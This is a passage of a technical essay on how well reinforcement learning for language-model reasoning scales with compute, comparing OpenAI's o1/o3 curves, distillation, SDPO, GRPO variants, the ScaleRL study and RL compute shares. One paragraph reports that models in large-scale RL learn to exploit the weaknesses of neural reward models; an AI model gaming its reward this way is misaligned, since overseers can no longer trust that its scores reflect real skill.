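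The post also accepts much of the argument that RL is inefficient. According to the post, RL still provides few bits of information and can only teach skills that require a small change to the base model. It could not teach a model English from scratch, for example. Developers therefore have to bring a model close to the desired behaviour by other means first, often through "mid-training" on examples that resemble the RL tasks. The post adds another inefficiency that makes Ord's comparison worse for RL. Chips process existing text in parallel, but a model has to generate a rollout one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

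The high value of each bit of RL signal is a good answer to the claim that RL must be weak because its signal is sparse, but it does less to settle the dispute about slope. If each bit is worth a thousand times more than a bit of pre-training, the whole RL curve moves to the left. The curve still flattens if longer rollouts steadily increase the compute needed to obtain each bit.

### Feedback on every token

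Denser feedback might remove the problem. If a model received useful feedback on every token, doubling the length of a rollout would double both the compute it uses and the feedback it provides, so longer rollouts would no longer divide the slope by k + 1. In principle, denser feedback could therefore make an RL curve steeper as well as shift it.

Such feedback can come from a better model. In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes its own rollouts, as in RL, and a "teacher" model grades every token. The training algorithm compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token in the same place, and the student learns to avoid tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The teacher only has to read the rollout, which takes much less computing time than writing one, and the student doesn't have to finish a rollout before learning from it.

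*On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a model-training service, reports a direct comparison by the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. They started with a model that had learned from a teacher model's written solutions and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME.

| Further training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | |
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
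| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation gained more points than RL with a tenth of the compute. When Thinking Machines tried the method on a model with 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% by continuing to train on a teacher's solutions would take 9 times as much compute if those solutions already exist, and 30 times as much if they have to be generated. It extrapolated the slower method's results to 70%, and it relied on further assumptions to estimate that RL would need about as much compute as that method.

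These savings are measured at a single score, so they are consistent with a shift in the curve but can't show that its slope is steeper. They also depend on an already trained teacher, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train it. The student's reward is highest when it behaves exactly like the teacher, so distillation is an excellent way to copy an ability into another model. But it leaves open how a company should train its most capable model, which has no better teacher.

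Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, removed the need for a stronger teacher. When a program fails, the computer usually reports more than the failure. It may name the line that crashed, the type of error and the input that caused it. Standard RL reduces all of this to a zero. In their method, SDPO, the model first attempts a problem without help. The same model then reads the attempt again with the error message in front of it and recalculates how likely each token should have been. In GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same credit, the rollout's reward minus the group average. In SDPO, a token's credit is:

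log (probability with the feedback / probability without the feedback)

A token gets a negative value if it looks like a mistake in hindsight and a positive value if it looks better than before. Rereading an attempt adds relatively little computation, because the model doesn't have to generate anything new.

On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. The advantage grew with model size, probably because larger models are better at recognising their own mistakes. SDPO can also learn from problems that the model has never solved, where a pass-or-fail reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. On very hard problems, which the original model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with a third as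 many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

The programming result is again a saving at one score and a higher final score. But Hübotter and colleagues also ran experiments without error messages, where the model compared its failed attempts with its successful ones. They trained two models on four science subjects and on tool use, and recorded the best score after one hour and after five hours on the same hardware. Averaging the ten pairs of results gives a rough idea of the slope.

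| Method | Best score within 1 hour | Best score within 5 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56% | 67% | 11 points |
| SDPO | 64% | 70% | 6 points |

SDPO learned much faster at first, but GRPO gained more from the extra four hours. With both models, GRPO was behind in biology after one hour and ahead after five. This doesn't prove that SDPO has a shallower slope, because each run has only two data points and SDPO's scores, which were already higher after one hour, may have been closer to the ceiling. Still, SDPO's early advantage looks like a head start, and these results don't support the idea that denser feedback steepens the curve.

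SDPO's answers were also up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's and more accurate. If shorter rollouts also work on harder problems, SDPO could weaken the link between progress and rollout length that Ord's argument depends on.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses written criticism in another way. The model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training then teaches it to produce answers like the second on its first attempt. This requires an extra rollout, but it gives the model a corrected solution to learn from when it might otherwise have had only a failed one.

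Another option is to train a separate model to score each step of a rollout. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, whether they scored single steps or whole answers, because it had found that models learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses in large-scale RL and that retraining the scorer takes a lot of extra compute. A simple check of the final answer is harder to fool. The sparse rewards of early RL were therefore partly a deliberate trade-off, and a developer who wants richer rewards has to find ones that stay reliable over a long run.

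Feedback on every token may also contain less information than the number of tokens suggests. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) tested this by distilling a teacher into a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters while ignoring a random share of the tokens. The student scored 71.2% with feedback on all tokens, 70.6% with feedback on only 10% of them, and 72.6% with 30%. A smaller student scored 30.2% with all tokens and 38.4% with 80% of them. One explanation, from *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is that feedback on different tokens often pushes the model in nearly the same direction, and some of the rest reflects quirks of a single rollout. A 10,000-token rollout may therefore provide far more than one useful signal but far fewer than 10,000. The slope benefits as much as before if the useful share stays constant as rollouts get longer, but some of the flattening comes back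 if that share shrinks.

Long rollouts also make it harder to assign credit. A model might choose a hopeless method in its second sentence and then carry it out flawlessly for 20 pages, so every token could look reasonable when judged on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) finds that token-by-token self-distillation can fail to credit such early decisions, and it adds a term to the training rule that accounts for what each choice leads to later. Thinking Machines had also tried rewarding tokens for their later consequences, but it saw no improvement on maths problems with a strong teacher, so it trained its student to consider only the next token. Early decisions should matter more in tasks where the model has to act for hours before anyone can tell whether it chose well. Those are also the tasks in which each rollout uses the most compute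 to produce a single bit of feedback.

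## How immature was the setup behind the early curves?

If the way RL works explains only part of the shallow slope, an unfinished recipe could explain the rest. Epoch AI's reply to Ord rests on this premise, which outsiders can check only indirectly because OpenAI has published very little about how it trained o1 and o3.

### What OpenAI has said about the recipes

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had trained the model with a large-scale RL algorithm that was "highly data-efficient". It did not name the algorithm or say how many training problems or how much compute it had used, and it was still investigating what would limit the approach. Three weeks later, members of the o1 team told an OpenAI Forum audience that they had prioritised science, maths and coding. One of them, when asked about failed ideas, guessed there had been hundreds.

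One experiment suggests that o1's mix of tasks left room for improvement. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI resumed RL from the finished o1, emphasizing hard programming problems. The model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1673 to 1807. But OpenAI didn't report how much compute this took or a comparison run on the original tasks, so the gain may have come from more training rather than better-chosen problems.

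OpenAI staff have mostly credited o3's improvement over o1 to scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed the gains to more RL when the company announced o3. But the recipe also changed. OpenAI used RL to teach o3 when to use tools such as web search and image analysis, and at least one later version of o3 had more recent training data. In The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI vice-president of research, described o1 as a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles, and o3 as the shift to using tools.

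Ashvin Nair worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before joining the coding company Cursor in 2025. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), a podcast interview, he said the recipe was clearly working by early 2024, months before OpenAI published the o1 chart. He said progress felt smooth from inside the company, with each run a little better than the last as the team added small improvements. Nair spent about a year studying how RL's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) interact and scale. He compared this with earlier work on pre-training, where networks scale well only if engineers initialise their layers correctly.

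According to Nair, OpenAI was still learning how to scale RL, so it may have used settings that suit small runs better than large ones, which would make the curve too shallow. But he also says that people who cared a great deal about how RL scales had been refining the recipe for months, so the o1 chart does not show a first attempt.

In the o3 system card, OpenAI described the training data only as diverse, including some from the public internet and some from partners. Outsiders do not know the reward, length limits or size of either model, or whether the points on the charts are successive stages of one run or separate runs with different settings.

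### RL's small share of the cost

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient because RL used so little compute. In Ord's own example, RL grew from 1% of pre-training compute for o1 to 10% for o3. A method that halved RL compute would then have saved only 0.5% of total training compute for o1 and about 4.5% for o3, so the incentive could have been weak. The same method saves 25% once RL uses as much compute as pre-training.

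Estimates of RL's actual share vary widely. The table gives some from Epoch AI, one from Ord's reading of an xAI chart, and two from *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026). Kourabi and Patel do not show how they got their figures, which cover all post-training, not just RL.

| Model | Compute relative to pre-training | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI, May 2025 |
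| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI, May 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI, May 2025 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Ord, October 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | under 5%, all post-training | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| Qwen models (Alibaba) | about 5%, all post-training | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |

Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, which left less for RL to do, so their figures, the two lowest, are a poor guide to o1. DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide, but the estimate that its RL used 20% as much compute as pre-training is probably much too high. That estimate assumes that RL training generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero implies about 53 billion, from 5.3 million rollouts at a generous average of 10,000 tokens each. Scaling the estimate down in proportion gives about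 0.5% of pre-training compute. The released R1 went through RL stages of its own, but these would have to be more than 30 times as large as R1-Zero's run to bring the total back to 20%. RL's share of GPU-hours would be higher than 0.5%, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. Even so, Ord's illustrative 1% looks realistic for a model like o1.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2025 essay, quoted by Epoch AI, that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still put RL spending well below pre-training spending at most labs.

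So RL was cheap, but the low cost explains less about the slope than Epoch AI suggests, because waste flattens the curve only if it grows with the size of the run. OpenAI may also have had more reason to economise than the cost of the final run implies. Epoch AI points out that developers may need many parallel experiments to find which problems and methods work, and that these could cost far more than the main run.

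If ten times as much RL compute would have added 15 points to o1's AIME score while raising total training compute by only about 9%, OpenAI probably stopped where it did for some reason other than the price of compute. The limit may have been time, engineering, or a shortage of good problems.

### When tasks are scarcer than compute

Jacob, the reader who pointed out that a constant handicap cannot flatten the curve, also argued that early RL compute was much easier to scale than data. A company can assign ten times as many chips to a run fairly quickly, but writing and checking ten times as many good problems takes a lot of human work. Developers would therefore have increased compute faster than tasks, and their models would have practised the same problems repeatedly.

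If o1 and o3 had trained on one fixed set of problems with rollouts of constant length, the model would have made 10,000 times as many attempts at each problem by the last point on the line as by the first. As training on a fixed set continues, more of what the model learns applies only to those problems, and each rollout adds less to its score on a new exam. This kind of waste grows with scale, so it could make the slope too shallow.

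Jacob expected the effect to fade because, as RL compute becomes expensive, spending on tasks becomes better value. He thought that once developers increase RL compute and tasks at a similar rate, RL's slope should move back towards that of pre-training.

Some evidence suggests that tasks were expensive compared with compute. Interconnects' *RL backlog*, a newsletter article from April 2025, says OpenAI took about 18 months to get the initial data for o1. Kourabi and Patel report that developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch. A simulated website for training often costs about $20,000, and they say OpenAI has bought hundreds. That comes to several million dollars for one type of task, whereas Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that the whole RL phase of DeepSeek-R1 cost only about $1 million.

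The argument is weaker for AIME than for most benchmarks, though. Developers began with maths because the answers are easy to grade, and decades of past competitions offer problems similar to AIME's. In his Latent Space interview, Nair said that RL can master the tasks it trains on but does not generalise far beyond them. A narrow task set should therefore hurt most on benchmarks that don't resemble it, and AIME resembled o1's training more than most benchmarks did. The lines on the charts also don't bend downwards, which would be the obvious sign of worsening overfitting. OpenAI may have added enough new problems to prevent this, or it may never have been very short of maths problems.

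### How much does o3's place on the line prove?

The best evidence against the hypothesis that the early recipe was immature is that o3's points continue o1's line. OpenAI had months to improve the recipe between the two models. Any change that reduced the compute needed to reach a given score should have lifted o3 above the old line, even if the slope stayed the same. But the score rose by about as much for the next tenfold increase in compute as for the earlier ones.

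o3's score was close to the maximum, which weakens this test. If o1's points followed Ord's straight line, they rose from 26% to about 72.5% over the first 1,000-fold increase in compute. An S-curve from 0% to 100% that passes through those two scores predicts 84% after another tenfold increase. o3 scored about 88%, which would take a 33-fold increase on o1's S-curve, so o3 performed as if its recipe were about three times as efficient as o1's.

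Something other than a better recipe could explain the difference. If o3's true score on the chart was 86%, the factor falls below two. Extra thinking time could also account for the whole difference. The same S-curve, applied to o1's inference results, implies that a model at this level needs only about 1.8 times as many tokens to go from 84% to 88%. OpenAI said it had increased inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude.

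Because scores are capped at 100%, the exam would also have hidden a much larger improvement. If o3's recipe had needed only a tenth of the compute, or if the S-curve's exponent had doubled after o1's last point, the predicted score would be 91%. That is only 7 points above the prediction for no improvement, or about one question on a 15-question exam. o3's score falls roughly midway between the two predictions, so it gives little basis for choosing between them.

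The step to o3 looks much bigger on Codeforces, where ratings have no maximum, than on AIME. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports ratings of 1258 for o1-preview (an early version of o1), 1673 for o1 and 2724 for an early version of o3. Similarly, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute separated o1-preview from o1, so these gains don't give a slope against compute. But they suggest the AIME line understates how much changed between o1 and o3.

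A change of base model could also distort the line. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use GPT-4o as their base, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also calls GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1. If they are right, better pre-training cannot explain o3's gains. But Kourabi and Patel also report that developers feed records of earlier RL runs back into mid-training, so models with the same base may still begin RL with different abilities.

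### The step from o3 to GPT-5

Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 extends the trend by another model, but it assumes that RL compute grew tenfold, which OpenAI has not confirmed. With a different growth factor, GPT-5's threefold reduction in tokens would imply a different tradeoff between RL and inference compute. If RL compute grew by a factor g, one order of magnitude more inference compute is equivalent to log(g)/log(3) orders of magnitude more RL compute.

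| Assumed increase in RL compute | Orders of magnitude of RL equal to one of inference |
|---|---|
| 3x | 1 |
| 10x | 2.1 |
| 30x | 3.1 |
| 100x | 4.2 |

A threefold increase would mean that RL scales as well as inference and Ord's gap disappears, while a hundredfold increase would make RL look twice as bad as he claims. In his MAD Podcast interview, Tworek called GPT-5 something like an o3.1, which suggests a modest step, but he was describing the model's character, not its compute.

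Token savings are also an uncertain measure of what RL compute adds, because developers can train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. It also reports that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million that December. Under Ord's rule, a saving of that size would require about 75 times as much RL compute. The comparison cannot refute the rule, because the two models probably differ in size and the cost fell only about threefold, but it does show that many things besides RL compute can affect a token count.

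The step from o1 to o3 is better evidence, since OpenAI at least disclosed a tenfold increase in training compute. But conciseness, tool training and newer data could all have contributed to o3's threefold saving in tokens. If they did, RL compute explains less of the saving, and Ord's rule overstates the gains from RL compute.

### Were other companies scaling better?

The estimates of RL's share also weaken Ord's inference that companies with similar models must be getting similar returns. If Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute after pre-training as during it, while Grok 4 used about as much for RL as for pre-training, the companies reached broadly similar results while dividing their compute very differently. Google may have had better RL, but it may equally have had a better base model. Kourabi and Patel favour the base-model explanation, crediting Google in particular with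 large gains from pre-training.

Nair's account offers Ord better support. He told Latent Space in late 2025 that the major labs had converged on fairly similar forms of RL and were back at about the same level, so their returns from compute were probably similar too. But similarity between labs at one time doesn't show whether later recipes improved on o1's. If all the labs had moved to a steeper curve together, their models would still have performed about equally well.

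## How much do better algorithms change the curve?

Outsiders can compare published algorithms on open models, though they cannot rerun o1's training with a newer algorithm. Most of these comparisons start from GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in 2024. A training step runs like this:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for each problem in a batch, often 16 of them, and a checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0.
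2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the rollout's "advantage". If 4 rollouts in 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.
3. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
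4. The system usually makes several updates from one batch, so by the later updates the model differs from the one that wrote the rollouts. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio: the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it.
5. Once that ratio has moved more than 20% in the direction the reward is pushing it, the token drops out of the update. This rule, called clipping, keeps the model from changing too much on the basis of old rollouts.

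GRPO's main attraction is its simplicity. Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the older PPO algorithm trains a second network to estimate how well a rollout should do. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of rollouts instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

How much the model learns from a problem depends on how evenly the group splits between success and failure. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if k rollouts in a group of G succeed, the strength of GRPO's update is proportional to:

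√(k(G − k)) / G

With 16 rollouts, this expression is 0.5 when half succeed, 0.24 when only one does, and zero when all or none do. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation in step 2, which squares the expression. A problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts then gets about a quarter of the weight of one it solves eight times, compared with about half under GRPO.

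### What later algorithms repaired

GRPO's clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%, so a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. Rare tokens may begin an important new line of reasoning, but GRPO stops reinforcing them almost at once. The model's answers become more alike, and it stops exploring. DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO from 2025, raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%. *DISPO* (2026) lists three other changes in DAPO: it replaces groups in which every rollout got the same reward, gives tokens in long rollouts the same weight as tokens in short ones, and penalises answers that run too long.

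CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update, so rare but important tokens still contribute. GSPO, which the developers of Qwen use, calculates one ratio for the whole rollout, because the ratios of individual tokens are noisy and one extreme value can dominate an update.

Another fault arises because most RL systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the model. These programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when running identical copies of the model. This adds an error to the ratio in step 4 that is unrelated to learning. MiniMax traced much of this error to the model's final layer and reduced it by having both programs calculate that layer in 32-bit precision.

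Other changes keep the hardware busy. Many chips sit idle if they all have to wait for the longest rollout in a batch to finish. In an asynchronous system such as PipelineRL, the generating chips start new rollouts as soon as they have room, and they switch to the updated model even mid-rollout. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) puts the combined gain in throughput at more than fourfold. A constant fourfold saving shifts the curve, and at o1's rate of improvement it would add about 10 points on AIME.

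### 400,000 GPU-hours of comparisons

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which introduced the S-curve formula, compared many of these repairs. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 maths problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each of them 16 times every 100 training steps. They then fitted the S-curve to the model's average pass rate, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and don't yet follow the curve.

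The first experiments were short runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, each changing one part of a baseline recipe that combined GRPO with DAPO's clipping. Calculating the final layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, far more than the study's error margin of 2 points. CISPO and GSPO also had much higher ceilings than DAPO. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all made little difference.

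DAPO was very sensitive to its clipping limit. Raising the upper limit from 26% to 27% lowered the ceiling from 53% to 48%, according to a chart in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. CISPO performed about equally well with its cap at 4, 5 or 8.

These ceilings are extrapolations, and a 4,000-GPU-hour run provides only about 17 evaluations to fit after the first 1,500 hours. The error margin comes from three runs of the study's final recipe, which was much more stable than DAPO. That margin may be too small for DAPO, so some of the 5-point drop could be chance.

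The study's evidence on stability is more direct. In many failed runs, a growing share of rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Once that share reached 10–15%, performance usually fell and did not recover. The next table shows roughly how far training stayed stable in each setup.

| Setup | GPU-hours of stable training |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,500 |
| With DAPO's upper limit at 26% | 5,000 |
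| With the 32-bit final layer | 6,000 |
| With CISPO | 7,000 |
| Best choices combined (ScaleRL) | at least 100,000 |

ScaleRL, the combined recipe, uses CISPO, the 32-bit final layer, PipelineRL and several smaller changes. The researchers removed one change at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time nearly all the ceilings agreed within the error margin. Even returning to DAPO's loss (the formula that turns advantages into updates) or dropping the 32-bit layer made little difference to the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model. Several of the changes had apparently been fixing the same instability, so any one of them could be dropped if the others stayed.

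The remaining difference was in efficiency. With the ceiling held equal, the exponent B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with DAPO's loss, so CISPO made the curve about 14% steeper. If it holds up, that is a real but small change in slope. The researchers considered the curves essentially unchanged when they varied the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, even though the fitted exponents ranged from 1.92 to 2.44. Those exponents exaggerate the differences because each fit had its own ceiling, but they suggest that 14% is close to the smallest difference the method can detect.

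PipelineRL also raised B. In its main text, the study attributes this to less idle time, but idle time would affect B only if it grew during the run, perhaps because longer rollouts kept more chips waiting. A better explanation, given in an appendix, is that PipelineRL trains on rollouts from a more recent version of the model, which would improve learning as well as hardware use.

### The 100,000-hour run

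The study's best-known result comes from a 100,000 GPU-hour run of ScaleRL. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, extended it, and found that the second half of the run followed it closely. A later fit to the whole run raised the curve's ceiling only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

This is good evidence that a stable recipe is predictable, since the curve correctly predicted that the run would level off. But the test was easier than the number of hours suggests. The compute only doubled, which is less than a third of an order of magnitude. According to the first fit, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and reached 98% by the end. The second half of the run can therefore have added only about 3 points, and unlimited further training would add less than 2.

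The levelling off supports part of Ord's case. ScaleRL, the best recipe in the study, has a higher ceiling than its rivals, but with one model and one set of problems it had almost nothing left to gain from more compute. In their conference slides on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the researchers warn that longer training can't make up for a recipe's low ceiling.

### Longer rollouts moved the curve without flattening it

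The study also tested whether long rollouts make RL scale badly by training ScaleRL with length limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. The table also includes a run with larger batches, which had a similar effect.

| Run | Ceiling | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer limit (32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batch (2,048 rollouts, up from 768) | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |

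With the longer limit, the model needed 4.4 times as much compute to make half its total gain, but its ceiling was 3.5 points higher. Based on the fitted values, the longer-limit run would overtake the standard run between 30,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting score.

Raising the rollout limit hardly changed the exponent. It moved the curve to the right and raised its ceiling, and the higher ceiling made the slope at the midpoint slightly steeper. So long rollouts do not in themselves produce a shallow curve.

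This doesn't refute Ord and Jacob's argument, which describes rollouts that keep getting longer as compute grows. Each run in the study had a fixed limit, so a longer limit increased its compute needs only once. A line through a series of models with ever longer limits could still be shallower than the curve of any single run. The extra compute would still help, though, because each longer limit also raises the ceiling.

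### Does the study show twice GRPO's slope?

Epoch AI claims that a better algorithm can more than double the slope. It based this claim on one chart in the study, which compares ScaleRL with four published recipes. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 61%. The recipes differ in several ways at once.

| Recipe | Loss | Generation of rollouts | 32-bit final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO | in alternation with training | no |
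| Qwen2.5 | DAPO | in alternation with training | no |
| Magistral | similar to DAPO | PipelineRL | no |
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | in alternation with training | yes |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | PipelineRL | yes |

The gap between the DeepSeek recipe and ScaleRL therefore combines the effects of a better loss, higher precision, fresher rollouts and higher chip utilization. Utilization affects the gap because the chart comparing the recipes measures compute in GPU-hours. OpenAI did not say how it measured compute for the o1 chart. If it counted arithmetic operations, higher utilization would not have shown up there.

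The DeepSeek run also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts were hitting the length limit, so part of ScaleRL's advantage comes from being compared with a run that was starting to fail. The o1 and o3 line shows no sign of a similar failure, which would probably have bent it downwards.

OpenAI may never have used plain GRPO. The newsletter Interconnects reports that in autumn 2025 a few employees of leading labs described GRPO as far behind their own methods. In the newsletter's view, this is true only of the original version, and the labs' advantage lies in knowing which set of fixes suits their model and data. Either way, a better algorithm's gain over original GRPO is probably larger than its gain over whatever OpenAI was using.

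ScaleRL's slope is also steeper partly because its ceiling is higher. For a model that starts at 30%, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61% increases the slope by about 40%. On AIME, the o1 line has little room for a higher ceiling, so a much steeper line would need a larger B. In the study's cleanest comparison of two losses, B was only 14% higher for one than for the other.

A 14% increase would raise the slope of o1's RL line from 16.5 to about 19 points per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would then take about 1,600x more compute, down from 4,300x. That reduction would be valuable, but the steeper slope would close only about a sixth of the gap with the inference line, which rises 30 points per tenfold increase. This estimate is probably a little low for better algorithms as a whole, since it covers only the change from DAPO's loss to CISPO, and DAPO is itself an improvement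 on GRPO.

It is doubtful whether this study's percentages apply to o1. Standard ScaleRL goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with about ten times as much compute, while the o1 and o3 line kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. A single run on a fixed set of problems improves quickly and then levels off, whereas OpenAI's points may come from several runs, with new problems added along the way. The difference in scale that Epoch AI conceded also matters. The study's longest run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but was for a far smaller model, and the DeepSeek recipe on the chart became unstable long before reaching that many GPU-hours.

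The study does support Epoch AI's case in a more general way, because it shows that small faults in training can make RL look less effective than it is. A small rounding error lowered the ceiling by 9 points in the early tests, and a researcher looking only at the training curve could easily have blamed RL itself. MiniMax published the precision fix in 2025, after OpenAI had trained o1. o1's training could have had a mild version of this fault, or a different one, without visibly bending OpenAI's line, but we can't tell from the study whether it did.

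### Comparisons from 2026

Studies published in 2026 mostly find that newer algorithms learn faster than GRPO, but disagree about whether they reach better final performance. *TIER* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to combine software tools, using three algorithms with the same number of rollouts. DAPO reached a reward of about 0.9 within 100 steps. A version of GRPO that normalises rewards across the whole batch took about 200 steps to get close to the maximum, but had the highest reward after 500. With the original GRPO, the reward stalled for a while and then jumped. All three finished with a high reward, so they seem to have differed in speed on a task that was too easy to show whether their ceilings differ.

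*SignalReasoner* (2026) found a more lasting advantage for GSPO and a related algorithm, GMPO. On maths problems from wireless engineering, models with 3 billion parameters learned faster with these algorithms than with GRPO and levelled off at a higher reward. In contrast, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found almost no difference between GRPO and the older PPO. After 250 training steps on an arithmetic puzzle, another 3-billion-parameter model had a reward of 0.575 with GRPO and 0.567 with PPO.

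These tests provide little evidence about slope because they cover a few hundred training steps, compared with 7,400 in the 100,000-hour run, and most of the gain from RL often comes near the start.

The name "GRPO" has also become less informative because many researchers now use it for versions that include the repairs. Cheng and colleagues, whose RL runs provided the AIME slopes discussed earlier, call their algorithm GRPO but use DAPO's clipping limits. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) makes more changes to its GRPO, which uses asymmetric clipping, doesn't divide by the standard deviation and ignores rollouts that were cut off. A new algorithm that only slightly beats a baseline like this might have beaten the original GRPO by much more. This is one reason gains reported in different papers can't simply be added up.

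Known training problems can return at very large scale. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model using a loss like CISPO's and a correction for the mismatch between the generating and training programs. The mismatch still grew as rollouts became longer, and it threatened to make training collapse. To get around this, the researchers collected the model's shortest correct solutions, trimmed them, trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them, and continued RL from that copy. This extra engineering was necessary to use more compute at all, and Tang and colleagues report that a few fairly simple changes were enough.

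The largest of the 2026 comparisons concerns a setting within the algorithm. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find out how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts. The total is the number of problems per batch times the number of rollouts per problem times the number of updates, so a developer can use a larger budget either to train for longer or to make more attempts at each problem.

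The best number of rollouts per problem grew with the compute budget. Scores levelled off after a quick rise when there were few rollouts, and rose more slowly but kept rising when there were more. A developer who found the best setting in a small test and kept it for a large run would therefore see a curve that flattened too early. Choosing the best number of rollouts for each budget keeps the curve rising for longer, without any change to the loss. The same trend appeared when PPO or CISPO replaced GRPO.

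One explanation for the benefit of more rollouts per problem is that they reduce interference between problems. An update that helps the model solve one problem can make it worse at another. Even among problems that the original model solved 30–60% of the time, some had a pass rate near zero by the end of training. More rollouts per problem made progress more even across problems.

Other settings also depended on scale or difficulty. The best learning rate rose with the square root of the number of rollouts per update. Two terms are commonly added to stabilise training, one to keep the model's choices varied and one to keep it close to the original model. They helped on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones. These results make it more plausible that settings carried over from small runs flattened o1's curve, a possibility raised in Nair's account.

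But the effect seems too small to double a slope. Varying the number of rollouts per problem changed the validation score by about 9% on easy problems and 3% on hard ones. The best number of rollouts also stopped rising at 512 on the easy set, though Cheng, Xie and colleagues tried up to 2,048, and at a lower number on the hard set. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number fell to 256, and the model began to overfit at 512. At that point, the supply of problems was limiting the model more than the algorithm was.

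## How much do better tasks, environments and curricula add?

Developers can also change the tasks a model trains on. GRPO and its successors learn nothing from a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail, so the model learns more from the same algorithm and chips when developers train it on problems it sometimes solves and replace them as it improves.

### How much compute unsuitable problems waste

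If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains both a success and a failure is:

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

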